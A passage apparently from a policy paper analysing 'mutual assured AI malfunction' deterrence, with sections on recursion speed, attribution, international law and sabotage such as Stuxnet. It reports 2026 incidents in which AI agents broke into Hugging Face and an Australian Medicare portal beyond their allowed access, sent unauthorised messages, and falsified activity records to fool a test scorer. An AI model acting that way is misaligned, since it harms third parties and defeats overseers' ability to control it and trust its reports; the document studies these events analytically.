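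The Soviet Union, by contrast, succeeded in hiding its biological weapons programme. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. It then expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian pharmaceutical work. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but some independent scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. One of them, the biologist Matthew Meselson, later led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team showed in *Science* that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

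Western governments knew of the programme but did not grasp its size for about 15 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. A civilian AI company could provide the same kind of cover for a recursion, and a rival might again depend on a defector to find out. But the largest AI projects need data centres that satellites can see, whereas laboratories for growing bacteria can be small. The Soviet programme never gave Moscow dominance over its rivals, and they had years to discover their mistake. A government that missed a recursion might not have that time.

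### How fast a recursion would go

Hendrycks and Khoja say that, by most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence. They attribute a shorter estimate, of days to weeks, to Abecassis. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* described a "fast takeoff" lasting minutes, hours or days.

These estimates depend on how far AI still has to go and how much a recursion would speed it up. Dividing one by the other gives the duration:

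| Progress needed, at today's pace | Research 10 times as fast | Research 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Five weeks | Four days |
| Ten years | One year | Five weeks |

Someone who expects a recursion to take weeks may therefore think that superintelligence is close, that automated research will be extremely fast, or a bit of both. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, imagining a decade of research done "in a year, or a month". Research would have to go ten times faster to finish in a year and 120 times faster to finish in a month.

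The recursion could be short because a developer could run thousands of copies of an AI researcher day and night and use better algorithms on the chips it already has. If each improvement also makes the next one come sooner, even the speeds in the table are too low for the later stages.

The argument for a longer response time is that research needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. If output rises with the square root of research labour, as in Cotra's simple calculation, a developer with a fixed stock of chips needs 100 times as much labour to go ten times as fast, and 10,000 times as much to go 100 times as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast by October 2026 is far below either speed in the table, though progress could still accelerate suddenly later.

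A rival might also have time to respond after the recursion, if Mazarr is right that many advantages would take years to matter. This delay would help against a new kind of missile defence, which would take time to build, but not against a cyberweapon, which a superintelligence might use as soon as it had written it.

### How long a response would take

The deterrer has to collect evidence, interpret it, decide what to do and act. The Cuban missile crisis gives some idea of how long this takes. Soviet missiles began arriving in Cuba in early September 1962, and an American spy plane photographed them about five weeks later, on 14 October. Analysts identified them the next day, President Kennedy heard on the 16th, and he announced a naval blockade on the 22nd. Even with clear photographs and a response that fell short of an attack, about six weeks passed between the first delivery and the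 first public response, long enough for a five-week recursion to finish.

For AI, the evidence would be less clear and governments would take longer to interpret it. Between June 2025 and April 2026, RAND ran seven two-hour games about a Chinese campaign that stirred up unrest over AI in the United States and led to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that the players struggled to work out who was responsible and choose a response in time to be useful. They faced a mixture of protest, propaganda and sabotage rather than a secret project, so the games are better evidence of how slowly officials decide than of how quickly they could recognise a recursion. Recognition could also be slow, since even developers do not always notice promptly what their own AI agents have done.

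Acting could be the quickest step if the deterrer prepared in advance. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that military cyber commands routinely look for ways to disrupt rivals' technology. However, a company could at any time close the security gaps that the sabotage depends on, and the deterrer might not find out until it tried to use them.

The speed of a recursion affects false alarms as well as missed projects, because a government with time to spare can check its evidence. The earlier warning was 32% likely to be right. If a second, independent and equally reliable report is also a warning, the probability rises to 81%. If it is not, the probability falls back to 5% and the government holds off. The second report would prevent nine out of ten mistaken attacks.

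A real project may succeed while the government waits for the report. Assuming a miss is still ten times as bad as a mistaken attack, the government should wait only if a dangerous project has less than a 10% chance of finishing in the meantime. Suppose the report takes two weeks. If a dangerous project is equally likely to finish at any point in the next six months, it has about an 8% chance of finishing before the report arrives, so the government should wait. If that period is four weeks instead of six months, the chance is 50%, and the government should attack on the first warning. Hendrycks and Khoja's estimate of months to years is therefore very important to their case, and so is the difference between three months and a year within that range.

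The second report also has to be independent. If two agencies both rely on an informant like Curveball, their agreement adds nothing.

A government could save time by authorising sabotage in advance or having AI interpret the evidence, but it would then have fewer chances to catch a mistake. Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يختبر أمن العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية*, an Arabic newspaper article, retells a recent example from the magazine The National Interest. An AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces got ready to intercept the ship before senior officials learned the claim was false. If this second-hand account is accurate, the officials avoided a confrontation because they still had time to check.

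### Attacking because the rival might attack

The discussion so far has considered only the rival's project. If both states have projects and each can sabotage the other's, they risk the spiral that Arnold fears, in which each side strikes because it expects the other to.

Even if neither side has started a dangerous project, a small fear of attack can grow until both prefer to strike first. Suppose a government would lose 20 by striking first and 50 by being struck first, so it prefers to strike once it thinks an attack is more than 40% likely. At first it sees only a 10% chance that its rival will attack because of a false alarm. But a nervous leader might respond to even that risk by striking first. If there is a 20% chance that the rival has such a leader, the total risk rises to 28%, which would lead some less nervous leaders to strike too. If half of all possible leaders would strike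 at that level of risk, the total reaches 55%, and even a government that started out calm prefers to attack.

The Cold War version of this fear was stronger in one respect, because a surprise nuclear attack might destroy the missiles that the victim would use to retaliate. Sabotaging a rival's data centre leaves the rival's missiles and most of its hackers untouched, so striking first gives little protection against being struck. Striking first may still appeal to a government that expects to lose its own project and does not want its rival to keep one. It would offer more protection if states came to depend on AI running in those data centres to carry out cyberattacks.

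The strength of the temptation also depends on what leaders expect to gain from winning the race. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily, because modern armies adapt to each other and great powers find it extremely difficult to defeat one another decisively. Leaders who accepted this would have less reason to race in secret. Those who did not might instead get ahead by launching an unfinished and unsafe system before their rival could launch its own, as Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes.

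This worry about nervous governments is central to the RAND critique of MAIM, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr's later essay quotes their warning that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Because nobody would know exactly when a rival's AI had become dangerous, each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia and could easily misread what it saw. They add that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the attack, which gives both states a reason to act quickly.

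### Whether a slow race is more dangerous

If uncertainty causes mistaken attacks, a longer period of uncertainty allows more of them. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about the implications in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is the period before AGI arrives, when states know that something transformative is coming but not how close their rivals are. She compares it to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would therefore prefer AI to advance quickly, provided governments can see it happening.

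Kreps also thinks AGI could make crises safer. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. If different countries' simulations produced similar results, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other. She acknowledges that such systems could reproduce their makers' false assumptions, and that an occasional invented answer could cause trouble if officials trusted it.

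Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, thinks speed is the problem because companies in a close race neglect safety and security. He points out that outside testers sometimes used to have many months with a new model before its release, but by 2025 they had days or weeks. He and Kreps also have different periods in mind. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

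Kreps's argument works if the risk of a mistaken attack stays about the same each year, however fast the race. At 2% a year, the total risk is 33% over a 20-year race and only 10% over a five-year one. But if the faster race raised the risk to 8% a year, its total would be 34%, about the same as for the slower race. A faster race could easily raise the annual risk, since governments would have less time to check each warning.

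Kreps also assumes that key governments can observe benchmark results and the size of training runs. Even this partial openness may be more than governments get. Kreps notes that a state that reveals its progress while its rival hides its own may put itself at a disadvantage. When Anthropic's progress sped up in 2026, outsiders who saw only its released models could not tell. If AI advanced quickly and secretly, governments would face the short warning times that Brundage fears and the ambiguity that worries Kreps.

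### Whether the danger comes from MAIM or from the race

Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but deny that MAIM causes them. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could lead states to attack early or by mistake, and they consider escalation "unavoidable" if states are rational and do not cooperate. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They think MAIM reduces these risks by giving states milder options and reasons to talk.

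There is some evidence that the AI race would be dangerous without MAIM. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which players take the roles of governments and companies in the race. Its developers reported in 2024, before anyone had proposed MAIM, that governments in the game sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI when they saw themselves falling behind. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* summarises *The Manhattan Trap*, in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman use game theory to argue that the race itself makes a great-power conflict more likely.

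RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with a model of the United States and China. The model starts as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does, although both would be richer if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the situation even less stable. But the model shows only what would happen if governments saw their choices this way. Evidence from a board game is also limited, because the players do not have to live through a war they start.

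RAND has also designed a game, Breakwater, to find out when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI, and how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they take. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents observations and hypotheses from early plays. These could suggest what to look for, but early plays of one game cannot establish how often real governments would attack.

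Even if the race would be dangerous without MAIM, MAIM could still add to the danger. Its escalation ladder gives a government less drastic ways to act on a doubtful warning. Suppose that mistaken covert sabotage does a tenth as much harm as a mistaken airstrike, and that sabotage would stop a dangerous project just as well. The probability that the warning is right then has to be only 1%, rather than 9%, for an attack to be worthwhile. A government that thought a warning 8% likely to be right would not launch the airstrike, but it would go ahead with the sabotage. The ladder makes mistakes less harmful but more common, so whether it helps depends largely on how often the victim of a small attack responds with a bigger one.

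Mild sabotage could also prevent a worse mistake. If it delayed a suspicious project by two months, the government would have time for the second report before it considered anything more drastic. But the victim would have to recognise that the attack was limited. If it took the attack for the start of a larger campaign, it might strike back at once.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja also assume that governments already largely share their view of superintelligence. They say that many American national security analysts do, and that we should expect Chinese analysts to be just as alert. Mazarr, by contrast, finds that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts mostly expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, in RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), worry about "self-induced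 fears" of what AGI will do. If Mazarr is right, neither government is yet close to attacking, and a public doctrine that leads each to expect sabotage from the other could create the fear that MAIM is supposed to manage.

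## Who is responsible for a project

A government that has judged a foreign project dangerous still has to aim its threat at someone. "Attribution" of a project can mean answering any of four questions:

- Who operates it, running the machines and experiments from day to day?
- Who controls it, deciding what it is for and how much to spend?
- Who is legally answerable for it if it harms another country?
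- Who could stop it?

For a nuclear weapons programme, the answer to all four questions is normally the same government. An AI project, however, may belong to a company in one country that rents machines in another. A state planning sabotage mainly needs to know who operates the project and where, while a state that wants to deter needs to know who could stop the project, because a threat achieves nothing if its recipients cannot comply.

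### Reaching someone who can comply

Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker for simplicity, although American AI companies are independent. He argues that the US government would probably take a more active role if China began sabotaging American projects. He may be right, but deterrence is supposed to work before any sabotage takes place.

A government with weak control over its companies may not try to restrain them. In the earlier model, racing against a well-informed rival was worth −18 to a state and holding back was worth −2, so holding back was better by 16. If the company's gains and losses are treated as the country's, and the government has only a 60% chance of stopping the company if it tries, then trying is worth 9.6 on average. If trying would also bring losses of 10 from lawsuits, reduced investment and weaker political support, the government will leave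 the company alone and risk the sabotage, even though it would prefer the project to stop.

A deterrer could also threaten the company directly. This might work for deterrence by denial, since a company that expects sabotage to ruin its investment has a commercial reason to choose different research, whatever its government wants. The government could weaken that reason by promising to pay for repairs. Punishment is less suited to companies, because sanctions or strikes on unrelated targets harm the whole country and the company bears only a small share of the harm. A deterrer that falls back on punishment, as Abecassis expects, therefore needs the target country's government to be able to control its companies. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose including companies as well as states in AI governance, which would partly avoid this problem.

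### When a state answers for a company

The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as existing law. Under the articles, a state is responsible only for conduct that counts as its own and that breaches one of its international obligations. Private conduct does not normally count. Four of the exceptions and rules matter most for AI:

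| Basis | When the conduct counts as the state's | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| State organs (Article 4) | Whenever they act officially, even if they exceed their instructions | A defence ministry's own laboratory |
| Delegated authority (Article 5) | When a law empowers a private body to do government work, and it is doing that work | A company with legal powers to run a state's cyber defences |
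| Direction or control (Article 8) | When the state instructs, directs or controls the particular conduct | A laboratory that automates its research on a ministry's orders |
| Adoption (Article 11) | When the state afterwards acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own | A government that takes over a company's hacking operation and defends it as policy |

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set a demanding test for control in its Nicaragua judgment of 1986. The United States had financed, armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court held that this support did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses, because responsibility required "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses were committed. The court did hold the United States responsible for the mining of Nicaraguan harbours by people it had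 paid and instructed. In 1999 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups, but the ICJ kept to its own test in 2007.

Under the ICJ's standard, subsidies, cheap electricity and government contracts would not make the United States responsible for what an AI laboratory does, but instructing the laboratory to begin an intelligence recursion would. A state programme like the one that the congressional commission proposed in 2024 would be the government's own conduct from the start. If AI agents in a government laboratory attacked a foreign network without orders, the victim could argue that the state was still responsible, because a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they disobey. The International Law Commission wrote that rule with human officials in mind, and no international court appears to have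 applied it to AI.

The main precedent for adoption is the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The International Court of Justice found that the students who stormed the building had not acted for Iran, but that their occupation became Iran's act once its leaders approved it and decided to keep the hostages. A government could become responsible for an AI company's conduct in the same way, though mild praise would not be enough.

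### Allowing harm from one's own territory

A state can also be responsible for failing to stop private conduct. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, inside Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines. The ICJ still held Albania responsible in 1949, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of others.

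The court inferred Albania's knowledge partly from how closely Albania had been watching the channel. It accepted that a state does not automatically know everything that happens on its territory, but it allowed a victim to rely more freely on indirect evidence because the victim cannot investigate there. A government worried about a foreign AI project would be in a similar position.

States disagree about whether this duty is binding for cyber operations. In 2015 a UN expert group that included Americans, Chinese and Russians agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations, but it listed this as a voluntary norm. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which international lawyers wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, treats the duty as binding but does not extend it to monitoring networks for possible attacks. France, Germany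 and the Netherlands also consider the duty binding, while Britain, Israel and the United States have doubted that it is.

If states had a binding duty to stop companies from violating other states' rights, the US government would have to take reasonable steps once it knew that an American laboratory's agents were breaking into foreign computers. Even then, the duty would not obviously cover training a powerful model, because training does not by itself violate another state's rights.

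### Whether developing dangerous AI breaks any rule

No treaty forbids states or companies from developing superintelligence. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only if the state has accepted the limits. Iran accepted limits and inspections when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so other governments could accuse it of breaking a promise. The United States and China have made no comparable promise about AI.

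Some projects would break other rules. A state that used AI to develop biological weapons would violate the Biological Weapons Convention, and one that threatened to disarm its rivals by force would violate the UN Charter. In either case, the state would breach the treaty by developing the weapon or making the threat, not by doing the AI research.

The danger of losing control gives foreign governments a somewhat better legal argument. In 2001 the International Law Commission also adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm from lawful but hazardous activities. They cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm as well as those with a high probability of significant harm. The state where the activity takes place is expected to assess the risk, require prior authorisation, and notify and consult the countries in danger. A foreign government could argue that an intelligence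 recursion fits this description. However, these articles are not a treaty either, and they apply to harm through physical consequences, such as a leak from a chemical plant. They would support a demand for information and precautions more readily than a demand to shut the project down.

### Whether sabotage would be lawful

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war", and that threatening sabotage is then a proportionate act of self-defence. The legal test for using force is now the UN Charter's, not whether an "act of war" has occurred. A state may use force only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and building a data centre or training a model is not an armed attack.

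Many governments accept that a state may also defend itself against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional standard comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Under this standard, the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming, and leave no time for deliberation. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor to prevent Iraq from eventually making nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Some governments and lawyers prefer a looser standard, under which a state can act at its last opportunity to prevent an attack. A recursion might be that last opportunity, but the state would still need evidence that its rival intended to attack, and a growing lead in AI is not evidence of that intent.

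These rules apply differently to different rungs of the escalation ladder. International law does not generally ban peacetime espionage. Sabotage that corrupts a training run without damaging equipment is probably not a use of force, but if its purpose is to make a government change its AI policy, the victim could call it unlawful coercion. Many states would also consider it a violation of their sovereignty. Many lawyers consider a cyberattack that wrecks machinery, as Stuxnet did, to be a use of force, and a missile strike clearly is one.

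A state that sabotaged a project without using force might offer one of two legal excuses. It could call the sabotage a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop breaking international law. This excuse fails if developing the AI breaks no rule, or if the project's conduct does not legally count as the other state's. It could instead plead necessity, which does not require a breach by the other state. It would then have to show that sabotage was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that the sabotage did not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state.

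The ICJ considered necessity in 1997, when Hungary used it to defend its withdrawal from a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia. The court rejected the plea, partly because the environmental damage Hungary feared was uncertain. It added that a distant peril could still count as imminent if it was certain to happen. A government that was sure a recursion would end in disaster would therefore have a better case than one acting on a warning with a 32% chance of being right.

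Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to change as governments understand the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Customary law can change if enough states act in a new way and accept it as lawful. The closest support for their view is the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the court could not decide whether using them would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. But even there the court was assuming a case of self-defence. Their claim is better understood as a proposal for new law than as a description of present law. A new right to sabotage would also belong to every state, so a government that claimed it would have to accept that rivals could use it against its own companies.

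Governments that fear for their survival may ignore the law. It would still influence what happened next, because a state that suffers an armed attack may lawfully use force in self-defence and ask its allies to help. As a deterring state escalates, its target therefore gains stronger legal grounds to escalate in response.

### Five cases

The four questions have different answers for different kinds of project:

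| Project | Who operates it | Who controls it | Which state might answer for it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private American laboratory | The laboratory | Its managers and investors | Usually none | The laboratory, or Washington if it has the legal power |
| Chinese company with close state ties | The company | The company, under state influence | China, if it directed the conduct | The company or Beijing |
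| American firm's data centre in a third country | The firm and a local partner | The firm | Perhaps the host, for harm it knowingly allows | The firm, its partner, the host or Washington |
| Tenant on a commercial cloud | The tenant, on the provider's machines | The tenant | Depends on the tenant | The tenant or the provider |
| Project using stolen model weights | The thief | The thief or a sponsor | The sponsor, if it is a state | The thief, its sponsor or the state where it works |

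The US government might need time to stop a private laboratory that refused to cooperate. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. Laws passed by Congress would give a president some powers over AI companies, but the companies could challenge the use of those powers in court. A willing company can act much faster, though not instantly. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had reports by 23 July that all its work involving the family of models mainly responsible had been shut down. It then found another version in use and shut that down on 29 July.

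The Chinese government could probably stop a company more easily than the American government could. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. Under the 2001 articles, close ties or even state ownership would not make a company's conduct China's own unless Beijing used its influence to bring about that particular conduct. If the United States threatened Beijing, however, deterrence would depend on Beijing's ability to stop the company, not on its legal responsibility. China would be threatening a government with less power over its companies, which partly offsets China's advantage in observation.

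Australia illustrates the third-country case. OpenAI (2025) announced a programme there to support "sovereign AI infrastructure", and Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches nationwide AI initiative in Australia* reported plans for a very large AI campus with the data-centre company NEXTDC. Suppose China came to see work at such a site as dangerous. The Australian government could close the site, but OpenAI might move the work elsewhere. The US government could put pressure on the whole company, but it has no authority over buildings in Australia. A physical attack on the site would be an attack on Australia, a US ally whose government might know little about the project.

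A cloud provider can cut off a dangerous tenant in minutes if it knows which tenant is responsible. If it does not, a rival may be tempted to sabotage the whole data centre and harm all the other tenants. Tracing activity to the provider's machines can also implicate the wrong party. During the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public, and used it as a relay. An investigator who traced the connection back would have come first to that customer, who had no other part in the attack. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

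If someone steals a model's weights, the original developer can't control what the thief does with them. OpenAI could isolate and encrypt its own copies of the model behind the July attack, but it could have done nothing about a copy in someone else's hands. Threatening the developer would then be pointless, and might do harm if it slowed a cautious company while the thief carried on. A rival could also blame the wrong project, because the thief's model would at first behave just like the developer's. The government with power over the thief may have ordered the theft, in which case it could stop the project but has already shown that it wants the project.

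### Developers who do not recognise their own systems' conduct

An operator may be late to learn what its own AI system has done, although it should be the first to know. This happened to OpenAI twice in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data had been affected.

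OpenAI's security system flagged unusual activity on 19 July, which staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the attack, and that it had come across one of OpenAI's server names in its investigation. OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

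The company had earlier clues. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet, but that the people who handled a related security failure in July did not realise how significant the messages were. In June, staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and decided not to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

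Even with the victim's help, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to make the connection. Rival governments would be slower to compare their evidence, though the AI-incident channel that Washington announced with Beijing in September might help. If the victim had been a Chinese AI company, Beijing could have taken the attack for American sabotage. Washington would have truthfully denied this, and OpenAI could have denied involvement in good faith until 20 July.

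Working out why the agents attacked took longer than identifying them. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that the models were trying to obtain the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three investigators found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the activity records the investigators checked, on a small scale and apparently to fool the automated scorer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. A foreign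 government trying to establish whether anyone had ordered the attack would have had much less evidence.

The other incident stayed hidden for longer. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message the next day and confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

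OpenAI's account also changed. Its email reported no evidence that the agent had obtained credentials. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI's statement of 28 September acknowledged that the agent had obtained them. The statement also listed activity affecting three other Australian agencies. In one case, OpenAI could not say how much of the information its agents should have been able to see, because that depended on the agency's access policies. Three months after the events, it was therefore still unclear whether some of the conduct had been an intrusion.

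These incidents can make a government's assurances less reliable. A government that promises its companies are not attacking anyone, or have not let AI take over their research, may be relying on companies that do not yet know otherwise. The July agents also coordinated with one another in ways their operator had not intended, so even an honest description of how a project is meant to work could be wrong. But these were stray actions among an enormous number of runs, and they do not suggest that a company could overlook its own billion-dollar training project.

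Under the 2001 articles, neither incident appears to have been an act of the United States, since nothing suggests that officials directed the agents or knew what they were doing. Australia dealt with the company instead. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and in November the Australian government accepted recommendations that AI companies should have to report such incidents immediately and that a new regulator should be able to penalise them. According to Computertrends' Czech report *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, companies can currently decide whether to disclose an incident, and the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

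METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, including what in a model's training caused its behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Even a cooperative developer might not be able to explain what its systems had done before a government facing a five-week recursion had to decide whether to act.

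## Whether the threat of sabotage is credible, sufficient and traceable

A government that has identified a dangerous foreign project, and knows who could stop it, still has to make its threat of sabotage believable. The rival must expect that the government would dare to attempt sabotage and that it would work. The threatened loss must also be large enough that the rival would rather give up the project. Strategists disagree about whether the rival would have to know who sabotaged the project.

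### What saboteurs could damage

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states could already cripple the most advanced AI projects. The hardware sits in enormous buildings, security at most laboratories is weak, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Companies could protect themselves, but securing everything would take time and money they need for research, and they would risk falling behind less secure competitors.

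Delaney suggests that China might sabotage an American model without destroying anything, by hiding malicious code in it or merely claiming to have done so. The US government might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes, and the government would struggle to dominate anyone without such uses. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the proposal also counts stealing a model's weights as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

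In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis replies that most sabotage would only slow a project down. The table lists the possible losses alongside what limits them.

| Type of sabotage | What the owner could lose | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with training | Recent progress on one model | Saved copies of the model |
| Hidden changes to a finished model | Trust in the model | Inspection, or retraining from an older copy |
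| Cyberattacks that break equipment | Chips or cooling equipment | Varied equipment, and staff who can switch it off |
| Interruption of power or chip supplies | Weeks or months of computing | Backup power, stockpiles, other suppliers |
| Physical attacks | Whole buildings | Other sites and other companies |

Sabotage that corrupts a training run does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and save copies as they go. Suppose saboteurs begin to corrupt a 90-day run on day 30, and the staff notice on day 50. If the staff can tell when the corruption started, they return to the copy from day 30 and lose 20 days. Noticing within an hour would have limited the loss to an hour.

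Physical attacks would do more lasting damage, but the researchers would still know how to train the model and would probably have copies of it elsewhere. The length of the setback would depend on how quickly they could find more chips. An American company could rent or borrow them from another American company. A Chinese company would have more trouble, because export controls restrict what it can buy and Chinese factories make fewer advanced chips.

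How much a delay matters depends on how far behind the attacker is. A six-month setback would let an attacker that was six months behind catch up, but it would close only a quarter of a two-year gap. The attacker could also use the time to negotiate or to prepare another attack. Abecassis doubts that the prospect of a mere delay would deter a state that believed its survival was at stake.

### Stuxnet

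Stuxnet is the best-documented attempt to hold back a strategic programme by cyberattack. The worm targeted the Natanz enrichment plant in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges concentrated the type of uranium that reactors and bombs use. Most experts believe the United States and Israel created it, though neither government has officially said so.

An early version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). This version could secretly close valves in six of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section of the plant while feeding the operators false readings. A later version changed how fast the centrifuges spun.

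Researchers disagree about what the attackers wanted. Chris Morton, in a chapter of *A Fierce Domain*, describes a weapon designed to damage centrifuges permanently. Van Dine, in a chapter for the Project on Nuclear Issues (2017), says the goal was to slow or halt enrichment. The Institute for Science and International Security observed that the early version could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking enough to make the operators suspicious, so the attackers may have accepted less damage in return for secrecy. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) argues that their aims changed. In this account, by 2009 they had realised they were conducting the first field experiment with a cyber weapon that causes physical damage, and they had become less careful about staying hidden.

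The damage is also in dispute. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reported that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of this type often broke, but not usually in such numbers. According to the Christian Science Monitor, Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges by November 2009, so it replaced about 11% of them, the figure Abecassis uses. A press report quoted in the essay *Stuxnet* puts the share at roughly a fifth. That estimate may count only working centrifuges, since Iran had installed many that it was not yet using, and 1,000 would be a fifth of 5,000 working ones.

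Estimates of the delay vary even more. In June 2012 David Sanger reported in The New York Times that Obama administration officials put it at 18 months to two years, and that other experts were sceptical. An assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security, quoted in the Iran Times, found that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but had not delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (Albright and Walrond, 2011) reports that monthly production of this uranium had risen to about 150 kilograms by 2011, although Iran needed disproportionately more centrifuges to produce it.

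Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Stuxnet had little effect on Iran's output, but it may have had more on its reserve of centrifuge materials. The Institute thought that Iran might have the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges. Iran had about 9,000 in place and had lost roughly 1,000 in routine operation, leaving materials for another 2,000 to 5,000. On those figures, replacing the 1,000 that Stuxnet broke used between a fifth and a half of what remained. The effect of an attack on an AI project could be just as hard to measure. A company might release its next model on time and still have lost the spare chips it needed for the one after.

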